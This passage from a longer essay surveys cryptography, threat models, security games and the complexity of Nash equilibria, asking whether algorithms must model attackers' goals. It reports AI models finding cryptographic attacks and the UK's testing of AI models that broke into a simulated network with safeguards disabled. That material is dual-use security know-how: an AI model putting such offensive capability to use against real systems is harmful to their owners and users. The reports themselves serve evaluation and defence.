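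In one protocol, a participant prepares several scrambled copies of the computation. The other participant opens all but one at random, checks them and uses the last. With ten copies, a single bad one goes unchecked one time in ten, so a cheat has about a 90% chance of being caught. Suppose a company would gain $1 million by cheating successfully. It would lose on average by trying if being caught cost it more than about $111,000, because 0.9 times that cost is more than 0.1 × $1 million. The attacker's motive matters only in deciding whether ten copies are enough. The proof that cheating is detected 90% of the time covers every efficient attacker, including one with no reputation to lose.

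*Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) assumes that the participants in a protocol have goals. A dealer has split a secret into shares, and three people need all three shares to recover it. Most schemes assume that the holders will pool their shares. Halpern and Teague assume that each holder mainly wants to learn the secret and would also like as few others as possible to learn it. If the other two send their shares, Alice learns the secret whether or not she sends hers, and by withholding it she learns the secret alone. If someone else withholds a share, she gains nothing by sending hers. The same is true for the other two, so nobody sends. Fixing the number of rounds in advance doesn't help, because nobody has a reason to send in the last round, so nobody has a reason to send in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

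Halpern and Teague's solution is a randomized protocol in which nobody knows which round will be the last. Gordon and Katz (2006) give a simpler version in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*. In each round, the dealer hands out shares of the real secret with probability β and shares of a recognizable dummy otherwise. The holders can tell whether the secret is real only after pooling their shares, and everyone stops for good if anyone holds back. Suppose learning the secret alone is worth 10, learning it together is worth 6 and not learning it is worth 0. Ignoring lucky guesses, holding back yields 10β on average, while cooperating eventually yields 6, so the protocol works if β is below 0.6. If learning the secret alone is worth 100, β has to be below 0.06, and the holders need more than 16 rounds on average. The designer therefore has to know something about what the holders want to choose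 β.

*Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) applies the same thinking to an outside attacker. In its zero-sum game, the designer chooses a protocol and the attacker then chooses how to attack it. The attacker is rewarded for each kind of security breach and penalized for each participant it corrupts. A designer who knows these incentives can get around some results that rule out security against an arbitrary attacker. A 2018 follow-up, *But Why Does It Work?*, analyses Bitcoin this way. The usual security argument assumes that honest participants control most of the computing power. For some applications, the paper replaces this with the assumption that participants maximize their revenue.

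All this work assumes rational agents, but it does not need behavioural models because the theorems take the payoffs as given. Anyone who deployed such a protocol would have to estimate those payoffs. The standard definitions of encryption and digital signatures assume neither rationality nor payoffs, so they could still be used under a rule against modelling goals.

### Cryptography as a fact about compression

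Part of cryptography's foundation can be defined without mentioning an attacker. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Pseudorandom functions, digital signatures and secure shared-key encryption each exist exactly when one-way functions do.

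Liu and Pass (2020) proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if it is hard to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. For an n-bit string x, let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. Computing Kᵗ is hard in the theorem's sense if there is a polynomial p such that no efficient randomized algorithm computes it correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The theorem holds for any polynomial t with t(n) at least (1 + δ)n for some δ > 0.

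A hard compression problem can be turned into a one-way function. The function takes a length and a program of that length, runs the program for t(n) steps, and outputs the length together with whatever the program printed. Someone who could invert this function could find Kᵗ(x) by asking for a program of length 1 that prints x, then one of length 2, and so on until the inverter finds one. The inverter must also work on random strings, not just on typical outputs of the function. Every n-bit string has a program only slightly longer than n bits, which contains the string and prints it, so the function produces each string with a probability at most polynomially smaller than 2⁻ⁿ. An inverter that rarely fails on the function's outputs therefore cannot fail on many strings. Since the compression problem is hard, the function must be somewhat hard to invert, and a standard construction makes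 it fully one-way.

In the other direction, a one-way function lets cryptographers build a generator that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. Such a string has a short program, made up of the generator and the seed, while most random strings do not, so an algorithm that computed Kᵗ could distinguish the generator's output from random strings. The harder part of the proof is making this work for an algorithm that is wrong on a small fraction of strings.

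A mathematician could study the compression problem without hearing of a secret message, but the theorem does not replace the rest of cryptography. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate without first sharing a key, seems to need stronger assumptions. A mathematician who knows that one-way functions exist must still specify what an eavesdropper sees before proving that a particular protocol is safe.

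### The dispute over provable security

Cryptographers often call a scheme with a reduction "provably secure". *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2007) argues that the phrase overstates what has been shown, because the proof depends on an unproved assumption and on its definition of an attack. The paper also criticizes loose reductions. Suppose a reduction turns a successful attacker into a program that solves the underlying problem only once in 2⁴⁰ runs. If the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than about 2⁸⁸ steps. Designers who choose key sizes as if the full 2¹²⁸ applied are assuming more security than the proof establishes.

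Proofs can also be wrong. Bellare and Rogaway published a method called OAEP in 1994 for preparing messages for encryption, and it became part of widely used standards. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the accepted proof of its security against a strong kind of attack had a gap. Other researchers soon found a different proof for RSA, the encryption system that mattered most in practice.

Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the criticism, which had circulated since 2004, rested on philosophical mistakes and a misunderstanding of theoretical research. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007) and argued that theoreticians and practitioners both tend to overlook what a security proof means in practice. Defenders can add that Shoup had a precise claim to check only because someone had written a proof. Stating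 explicit bounds such as q/2ⁿ + ε partly answers the complaint about loose reductions, because readers can put in their own numbers.

Koblitz and Menezes seem to be right about the name and about the arithmetic. But understanding attackers' motives better would not have helped anyone find the gap in the OAEP proof or tighten a loose reduction.

Recent work with AI supports their warning about the gap between an assumption and the scheme built on it. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents generate and test possible attacks before a person reviewed them. Eight published constructions failed at their stated parameters or did not meet their claims. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, that could be opened to any message. In every case the fault was in what had been built on the assumption rather than in the assumption itself.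 Sometimes a public formula revealed a relation that the scheme had to hide, and sometimes the analysis used a different probability distribution from the one stated.

Supporting assumptions fail too. Craig Gentry's 2009 system for computing on encrypted data was celebrated as a breakthrough, but according to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), a quantum computer could break it in polynomial time when the system uses the standard algebraic structure.

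Software that checks proofs is one response to human error, but someone has to translate the scheme into the checker's language. *CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on tasks of this kind, using 700 formal descriptions of 677 schemes. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 48.7 out of 100. When it had to write a whole description from scratch, the checking software could process only 15% of its attempts, compared with 62% when it filled in missing parts. The models were better at fixing code that would not run than code that ran but contained a subtle mistake, such as leaving out something the attacker can do. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

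### Attacks found by AI

AI systems have since found weaknesses in the mathematics itself. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering as protection against quantum computers. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. Mythos found one in about 60 hours of work, with occasional human guidance, for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸.

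The larger versions of HAWK still cannot be broken in practice. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits of security instead of the intended 128. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme anyway.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the basis of the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in n, the size of each structured component, but the standards keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions, many more than already known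 attacks need. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is still somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. Other results in the same release strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure.

An even wider gap between theory and practice appeared in October, when OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis says that checking whether a logical formula has a solution takes exponentially long in the worst case, and computer scientists had based many other results on it. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Koblitz and Menezes had warned that a guarantee for large enough keys may not cover the keys people use,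 and an attack that works on large enough keys may likewise not work on those.

These attacks exploit algebra and counting, and HAWK's lattice has the same symmetries regardless of what its designers or attackers want. The attacks do not show that an AI trained without human writing could find them, since Mythos learned from such writing and began with a long literature review. The work also unexpectedly involved other agents, as one copy of Mythos dismissed the key idea for HAWK as infeasible, a second copy made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

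Mythos also made the best attack of its type on a weakened AES 200 to 800 times faster. It first called the problem hopeless, and a researcher had to urge it to continue. It then spent days proposing and testing transformations, discarding most of them, before it found one that removed a 256-way guess. A rule against modelling opponents would allow this work, even though it is a long internal search for whatever makes an attack succeed.

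## Does computer security require modelling the people who attack?

Cryptographers can ignore why anyone would want to break a cipher, but a cipher is only one part of a working system. The people who run the system must also protect passwords, backups and buggy software on a limited budget, so they have to decide which attacks to defend against. Security engineers base this decision on a threat model, a statement of what they assume attackers want, know and can do.

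### Threat models and attack trees

*The Role of the Adversary Model in Applied Security Research* (Do, Martini and Choo, 2018) describes an attacker by assumptions, goals and capabilities. For example, a dental clinic might keep its patients' records on a server, take bookings through a website and back everything up each night to an encrypted disk. Its threat model might assume that the attacker is a stranger with no password and no accomplice on the staff. The attacker's goal is to read the records and sell them. The attacker can send any request to the website, email the receptionist and buy lists of passwords leaked from other sites, but can't break modern encryption.

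A precaution can help against one attacker and hurt against another, depending on their goals. The backup gives an attacker who wants to read the records another copy to steal, but it lets the clinic refuse to pay an attacker who scrambles the records and demands a ransom. The clinic could avoid guessing at goals by adopting a general standard, such as the one Böhme (2024) gives in *Guarantees in Security*, that attackers should not be able to read what they shouldn't, write what they shouldn't or disturb the service for others. That standard covers every attacker, but a clinic with one part-time technician still has to choose what to fix first.

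Misjudging an attacker's capabilities can make a weak design look strong. Mayrhofer and Sigg (2022), in *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication*, surveyed methods for unlocking phones and found that researchers often tested them against weak attackers, which made the results too optimistic. Borrowing the Dolev–Yao attacker from protocol analysis doesn't solve the problem, because that attacker controls the network, whereas people unlock their phones in public, where someone can watch over their shoulder or later read the finger smears on the screen.

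An attack tree, a diagram that the security expert Bruce Schneier popularized in 1999, breaks an attacker's goal down into ways of reaching it. With invented costs, the clinic's tree might look like this:

- Read the patients' records by any one of these routes:
  - log in as the receptionist, either by tricking her out of her password ($300) or by trying leaked passwords ($500)
  - find and use a flaw in the booking software ($20,000)
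  - steal the backup disk ($2,000) and also obtain the key that decrypts it ($6,000)

An attacker who can choose between options pays for the cheapest one, and an attacker who needs several things pays for all of them. Reading the records therefore costs $300. Suppose the clinic gives its staff small devices that they must plug in whenever they log in, which raises the cost of both login routes to $15,000. The cheapest route is now the backup, at $8,000, so an attacker who expects to sell the records for $5,000 has no reason to try.

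A program can do this arithmetic without modelling anyone, but the $5,000 is an estimate of what the attacker stands to gain, and the $300 depends on how easily a busy receptionist falls for a trick.

CPS-VO's *Adversary Models*, a discussion page for security researchers, points out that modern cryptographers defend against every feasible attack program, including programs that nobody knows how to write. Similarly, a chess program that never loses must exist in principle, but nobody can write one. The page suggests studying attackers with limited ingenuity, since real attackers have to devise their attacks. A defender who planned for such attackers could use less protection, but would be vulnerable to a cleverer one.

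Engineers can find evidence of what attackers do in ATT&CK, a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from reports of real intrusions. Its entry on phishing, which covers the trick on the receptionist, is filed under the attacker's immediate purpose of getting a first foothold. The entry lists variants such as attachments, links and phone calls, groups that have used them, and defences such as staff training and message filters. The clinic can use the entry to look for missing branches in its tree. In the terms of the box games, the catalogue is a psychology, like the data on which box students prefer.

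### Guarding against someone who picks the target

A simpler example from physical security shows how much a defender gains by knowing the attacker's goals. A museum has one guard and two treasures, a painting worth 10 and a vase worth 5. A thief will try to steal one of them. If the guard is protecting that treasure, the theft fails and nobody gains or loses. Otherwise the thief gains what the museum loses, so this is a zero-sum security game.

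If the guard watches the painting with probability p, the thief expects 10(1 − p) from trying for the painting and 5p from trying for the vase. The museum wants the larger of these numbers to be as small as possible, which happens when they are equal:

10(1 − p) = 5p, so p = 2/3.

The thief then expects 10/3 from either target. In equilibrium he tries to steal the painting only a third of the time, although it is worth twice as much, because the guard is usually next to it.

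The museum needed only its own price list to work this out. Its average loss of 10/3 holds against every thief, just as the fair coin's guarantee in matching pennies holds against every opponent.

Suppose the painting is too famous to sell and is worth only 2 to the thief, while a collector has offered him 8 for the vase. The museum's losses are still 10 and 5. If it keeps to the two-thirds schedule, he tries to steal the vase and the museum loses 10/3 on average, as before. If it knows what each piece is worth to him, it can do better by having the guard watch the painting only a quarter of the time. After observing the guard for some weeks, the thief expects 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 from the painting and 8 × 1/4 = 2 from the vase. He still tries to steal the vase, but the museum's average loss falls to 5 × 1/4 = 1.25.

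The museum takes a risk by relying on those prices. If the thief can sell the painting for 10 after all, he will try to steal it, and the museum will lose 7.5 on average, more than twice the maximum average loss under the two-thirds schedule.

In August 2007 police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program based on this kind of game (Pita, Jain and colleagues, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, 2008). It randomized the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the dog patrols in the terminals. It assumed that an attacker could watch the patrols before choosing a target, and it allowed for several types of attacker with different values. The defenders therefore had to estimate what success or failure at each location would be worth to the attacker and to themselves. Attacks on airports are too rare for the record to show how many the schedule prevented.

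ARMOR also assumed that each attacker picks the best target without fail. People often don't, and a model called quantal response allows for this. The attacker chooses target i with probability

exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ),

where Uᵢ is the expected payoff from target i and λ measures how reliably the attacker favours better targets. If λ is 0, the choice is random. With payoffs of 2 and 1 and λ equal to 1, the attacker picks the better target 73% of the time. As λ grows, the model approaches perfect rationality.

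It was unclear at first whether such models were worth using. A rival method called MATCH had outperformed the leading behavioural model, even when that model had plenty of data. MATCH limits how much attackers' mistakes can hurt the defender, without predicting which mistakes they will make. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) then tried a better model in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*. They replaced Uᵢ with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward for success and the penalty for failure, and fitted the weights to people's choices.

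In experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, defences based on the new model did better than MATCH. Some of the players were security intelligence experts, who chose more rationally than the online workers. The new model still beat the assumption of perfect rationality against these experts, but its lead over MATCH was smaller. The players knew the payoffs of an artificial game, so these results are weak evidence about real attackers, whose payoffs the defender has to guess. MATCH also uses the attacker's payoffs, so a museum that is not allowed to model goals at all can use only the two-thirds schedule.

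### Software that is safe on every input

A large part of software security works like that schedule, because it deals with every input, regardless of anyone's motives. According to Böhme, the largest class of security flaws today comes from undefined behaviour, especially mistakes in handling memory. A famous example is Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. One computer could send another a short message labelled as much longer and get back whatever lay next to it in the other computer's memory, possibly including passwords.

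A memory-safe program reads and writes only the memory it has set aside for the purpose. OpenSSL should have ensured that, for every message and every claimed length, the reply contained nothing from outside the message. This requirement doesn't refer to an attacker, and a harmless program that got the length wrong by accident could have caused the same leak.

To prove memory safety, a verifier must show that every memory access stays within bounds. For a loop that copies n bytes of a message one at a time, the verifier can use the statement "the number of bytes copied so far is at most n". This is true before the loop starts, and each pass keeps it true, so it holds however many times the loop runs. If the program has already checked that n is no larger than the length of the message, no input can make the loop read past the end.

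Functional correctness is a stronger property, which requires a program to meet its specification on every input. A sorting program that always returns an empty list is memory safe but not correct. The best-known correctness proof is for seL4, an operating-system kernel, which controls how other programs use the computer's memory and devices. Its developers proved that the kernel's code can do only what an abstract specification allows. A later proof covers confidentiality, which means roughly that if two runs differ only in information that a program may not receive, that program receives the same information in both. Böhme puts seL4 at 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof.

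Critics long doubted that program verification could become common. In a 1979 paper that Böhme quotes, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that it would fail because it lacked a social process like the one that gives mathematicians confidence in a theorem. But software can now check the proofs, and AI can write many of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) puts the work on seL4 at 20 person-years. In a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found.

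These proofs have stated limits. For example, one shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, provided that they run as a single thread and the input is within a set size. Such a proof doesn't depend on who might send the input, so the work would suit an AI that isn't allowed to model opponents.

Some evidence also suggests that proofs of this kind hold up in practice. *The HACMS program*, an account of a US military research programme, describes a test of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. In 2011, John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers for the language C. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but only in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware. After about six processor-years of testing, he had found none of the middle-stage errors in CompCert that he found in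 all the other compilers.

### Attacks from outside the model

A proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down. In 2018 Google added Markup, a tool for cropping pictures, to Android. Böhme recounts that researchers discovered in 2023 that the cropped part was still in the file. Someone who cropped a credit card number out of a photo might therefore have shared the number anyway.

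Gruss's *Every Threat Model is Wrong* gives the example of a program that checks six-digit login codes. The program compares the typed code with the correct one digit by digit and stops at the first mismatch. It accepts the right code and rejects every wrong one, so it meets any ordinary specification. But an attacker who can observe how many digits the program compared can work out the code one digit at a time, in at most 6 × 10 = 60 guesses instead of 1,000,000. This is a side channel, a leak through timing, power use or another physical effect of running a program.

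A side channel also broke part of seL4's guarantee. To save time, processors predict what a program will do next and start on it early. The Spectre attack, disclosed in 2018, infers secrets from the small timing differences this causes, and the seL4 proof did not cover timing. The developers could forbid the behaviour that Spectre exploits, but Böhme thinks that to restore the full guarantee they would have to define every way a processor's shortcuts can depend on a secret, including shortcuts not yet invented.

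Engineers in other fields can protect against failure by being pessimistic, for example by designing a bridge for stronger winds than ever occur. Gruss argues that this does not work against an adversary, who can attack the system in a way the threat model does not cover. In a Rowhammer attack, for instance, attackers flip bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. When researchers report attacks like these, manufacturers sometimes answer that they are "not part of our threat model", to which Gruss replies that the attacks still work.

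Researchers found these attacks by studying chips rather than people. Once they know about a side channel, they can state the missing security property without mentioning an attacker. For timing, the property is that the running time doesn't depend on the secret, whatever the public input. Gruss proposes a similarly general defence against Rowhammer. It uses a cryptographic check to detect any number of flipped bits, so that an attack slows the computer down without making it insecure.

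Such defences cost money and slow programs down, though, and some are impractical. Manufacturers advise programmers to make running times constant, but Gruss says this is impossible for general-purpose code. Somebody still has to decide which leaks matter, and that depends on who could measure them. The dental clinic can probably ignore attackers who would need to put a probe on its processor, but a maker of bank cards has to consider them.

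### Can anyone test a claim about security?

Defenders would like to know which precautions work so that they can spend money sensibly. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argues that some of the most common advice cannot be tested. A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but years without one do not show that it is secure, since one may still happen. To refute the claim that a secure password needs at least eight characters, someone would have to produce a shorter password and establish that it is secure. Herley has used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this does not refute the claim.

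Formal proofs do not avoid the problem, because they depend on assumptions about attackers. If a proof wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will expose the mistake. A designer who takes the worst-case approach can make a proof more cautious by assuming that attackers have more powers. The drawback is that no observation will ever show that attackers lack those powers and that the extra caution was wasted.

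Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* traces several bad habits to this asymmetry. New attacks give people reasons to add precautions, but nothing gives them a reason to drop one, so precautions pile up. For decades, organizations required digits and special characters in passwords because they assumed people would then choose random-looking strings. When researchers measured what people did, they found that the rules had not had that effect. The mistake was about users, not attackers, and an AI that knows nothing about people would have trouble noticing it.

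Like Koblitz and Menezes, Herley and van Oorschot warn against reading too much into security proofs. They cite a version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, that researchers broke despite a proof of its security. The proof left out differences in how real programs report errors.

Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, reply that this criticism relies on an outdated philosophy of science. Meteorologists can't create hurricanes for an experiment, but they still learn from structured observation, and security researchers can do the same with case studies, natural experiments and trials. Böhme accepts that nobody can guarantee the security of a real system, and proposes that researchers look for an attack that succeeds despite a defence, repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and start again.

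Herley's argument is sound for claims with no time limit, but many useful claims can be given one. "Attackers will break into fewer accounts that follow this rule next year" is a prediction that a trial could refute. The dispute therefore matters less for research than it first appears, if researchers state what they will measure and for how long. But the result of such a trial would depend on what attackers choose to do, and might no longer hold once they change their methods. An AI with no information about attackers could prove that a defence is sufficient under stated assumptions, but it could not determine whether the defence is worth the resources it requires.

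### AI in attack and defence

AI has recently changed what attackers can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network. With their safeguards switched off, the models broke in on every completed run, although the institute had not planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Nobody was defending the network, so the models had to understand computers but not outguess a person.

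The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. One of the NCSC's technology chiefs expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, although it also helps software makers find and fix flaws faster. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. The dental clinic may therefore be able to keep the goals in its threat model, but it should not assume that finding a flaw in its booking software will still cost $20,000.

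## When must an algorithm reason about what others want?

A museum guard and a thief want nearly opposite things, but drivers who share a road usually slow each other down only as a side effect of trying to get home. Algorithmic game theory studies situations like this, in which every participant is a rational agent with its own goal. Besides designing rules, such as those of auctions, researchers have mostly asked how much people lose by acting selfishly instead of following a common plan, and whether anyone can compute what selfish participants will end up doing.

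### What selfish drivers cost one another

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it never takes longer than the wide one. Every driver therefore chooses the narrow road, and everyone's journey takes an hour.

A planner who could assign the roads would send some drivers the other way. With a fraction x on the narrow road, the average journey takes

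x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1

hours. This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers still need an hour, and the other half need thirty minutes. Nobody is worse off than before, but the plan falls apart without enforcement because anyone on the wide road can save time by switching. The ratio between the cost of the worst equilibrium and the lowest possible cost is the price of anarchy. Here it is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

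*When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) pairs this example with one that Dietrich Braess published in 1968, in which a new road makes traffic worse. Two routes each have a narrow stretch and a wide stretch, in opposite orders. Drivers split evenly and take 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours. The city then builds a very fast link between the midpoints. All drivers now use it to take both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones, and the journey takes two hours. The ratio is again 4/3.

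*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) shows that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any network where the delay on every road has the form ax + b, with a and b not negative. *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses) gives a short proof. Let x be the traffic on a road in equilibrium and y the traffic on the same road under the best plan.

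1. In equilibrium, every driver already uses a fastest route. If the delays stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, moving everyone to the planner's routes could not reduce the total time. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most the sum of (ax + b)y over all roads.
2. That sum differs from the planner's true cost because the delays would really change with the traffic. On each road the difference is (ax + b)y − (ay + b)y = a(x − y)y. This is largest when y is half of x, so it is at most ax²/4, which is no more than a quarter of the road's equilibrium cost, (ax + b)x.
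3. Adding up the roads, the equilibrium cost is at most the planner's cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost. Three quarters of the equilibrium cost is therefore at most the planner's cost, which gives the ratio 4/3.

The limit on how delays grow is essential. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) replaces the narrow road's delay x with a power of x. If the delay is x¹⁰⁰, selfish drivers still all take the narrow road, and the trip takes an hour. A planner who sends 5% of them along the wide road cuts the average to about 0.056 hours, so the average trip under selfish driving is about 18 times as long. This ratio grows without limit as the power increases.

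The ratio seems to be much lower on real roads than in the worst case. Transport engineers often use formulas with fourth powers, for which the worst possible ratio is 2.151. But Correa and colleagues cite a computational study of realistic networks in which the largest ratio was 1.15. For Singapore, *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22 for an upper bound on the ratio.

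To use the 4/3 bound, a planner needs to know nothing about drivers except that they want short journeys. By the three-way test this is a goal, though a minimal one. She can find the equilibrium without following any driver's decision, because Martin Beckmann and colleagues showed in 1956 that the equilibrium traffic minimizes a single function. For these delays, the function is the sum of ax²/2 + bx over all roads. For Pigou's roads it is x²/2 + (1 − x), which on the range from 0 to 1 is smallest at x = 1, when everyone takes the narrow road. A program could minimize this function without representing drivers at all. But if many drivers preferred the wide road for its scenery, the function would be wrong, and someone who knew about drivers would have to correct it.

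### Following a line to an equilibrium

Most games have no single function to minimize. To define an equilibrium in general, let σ be a list of strategies, one for each player, where a strategy gives the probability of each move. Let Uᵢ(σ) be player i's expected payoff. The list is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy s,

Uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(σ),

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, a player may be able to gain by switching, but never more than ε.

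John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has such an equilibrium. One version of his proof uses a function that takes the players' current probabilities and shifts each player toward moves that would give them a better result. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that a continuous function of this kind leaves at least one set of probabilities unchanged. No player can do better by changing only their own probabilities in that set, so it is an equilibrium.

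The proof does not provide a fast way to find the point. Linear programming does for two-player zero-sum games, as it did for the box game. For other games, computer scientists first had to work out how to describe the difficulty. They usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but NP-completeness applies to yes-or-no questions. As Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

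Christos Papadimitriou introduced a class of problems called PPAD to deal with this. Its defining problem can be pictured as a town with 2¹⁰⁰ houses. Each house has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out, and a short program gives both arrows for any house. House number zero has an arrow out but none in. A walker who starts there and follows the arrows can never return to an earlier house, because that house would need an extra arrow leading in. Since the town is finite, the path must end somewhere. The task is to find a house where some path ends, or a house other than zero where one begins. Walking to the end could take about 10³⁰ steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in every such town. A problem is in PPAD if an efficient program can translate it into this one, and it is PPAD-complete if an efficient program can also translate this one into it.

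A game with two players and two moves each shows how the search for an equilibrium becomes a walk. The two players' probabilities fix a point in a square, and Nash's function gives each point a direction to move. We cut the square into tiny triangles and colour each corner red, yellow or blue according to its direction. If a triangle has all three colours, its corners are nearly the same point but have conflicting directions. This can only happen where the function barely moves the points, so the triangle is close to an equilibrium.

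One way to find a three-coloured triangle is to treat every side with one red end and one yellow end as a door. A three-coloured triangle has exactly one door, and any other triangle has two or none. The colouring can be set up so that the outer boundary has only one door. Someone who enters there and keeps going through new doors never has more than one way to continue, and can only stop in a three-coloured triangle.

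### Players who do arithmetic

The reduction in the other direction, from lines to games, shows that equilibria are hard to find. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for four players, allowing for a tiny error. Tim Roughgarden's lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recount how others quickly refined the result, until Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended it to two players. In the full version, *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), Chen, Deng and Teng also proved that the problem stays PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game.

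The proof for four players uses games whose equilibria perform arithmetic. In one such game, players A, B, C and D each choose "go" or "stop", and A, B and C go with probabilities a, b and c. D earns 1 for stopping if A and B both go, which is worth ab on average, and 1 for going if C goes, which is worth c. C earns 1 for doing the opposite of D. If c were larger than ab, D would always go, so C would always stop and c would be 0. If c were smaller than ab, D would always stop, so C would always go and c would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so c = ab in every equilibrium, and the game multiplies a and b. Similar games can add and compare numbers, and combining them produces a circuit whose equilibrium encodes the end of a line.

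The players in this game don't resemble people, and the payoffs only make the arithmetic work. An AI could learn the whole proof without predicting what anyone wants. A rule that banned game theory but allowed fixed points would also achieve little, because Chen and colleagues show that a fast program for finding equilibria would yield a fast program for finding fixed points, and vice versa. But an equilibrium is defined by what each player would do given what the others do. Someone who worries that an AI might pick up strategic thinking from exercises could object to that pattern even when the players are parts of a circuit.

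Accepting an approximate equilibrium does not help much. For a fixed error, the number of steps the classic algorithm takes grows like n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the number of moves, which is faster than any polynomial. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that for some fixed error no algorithm does much better, assuming that finding the end of a line takes close to exponential time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, report that the best polynomial-time method for two players guarantees an error of about 0.31 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. In a game with prizes up to $100, a player might still gain $31 on average by switching. They also show, under Rubinstein's assumption, that for any fixed error below 1, there is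 some number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that error.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not overturn this, because Rubinstein's assumption already allows for savings of that size. Another result from OpenAI's model, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), strengthens the case for hardness. It is a PPAD version of the PCP theorem, a central tool for proving that approximate answers are hard to find. Combined with earlier work that Deng and colleagues describe, it implies that some games on networks remain hard to solve even if a solution may leave a small share of the players dissatisfied.

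### Do people end up in equilibrium?

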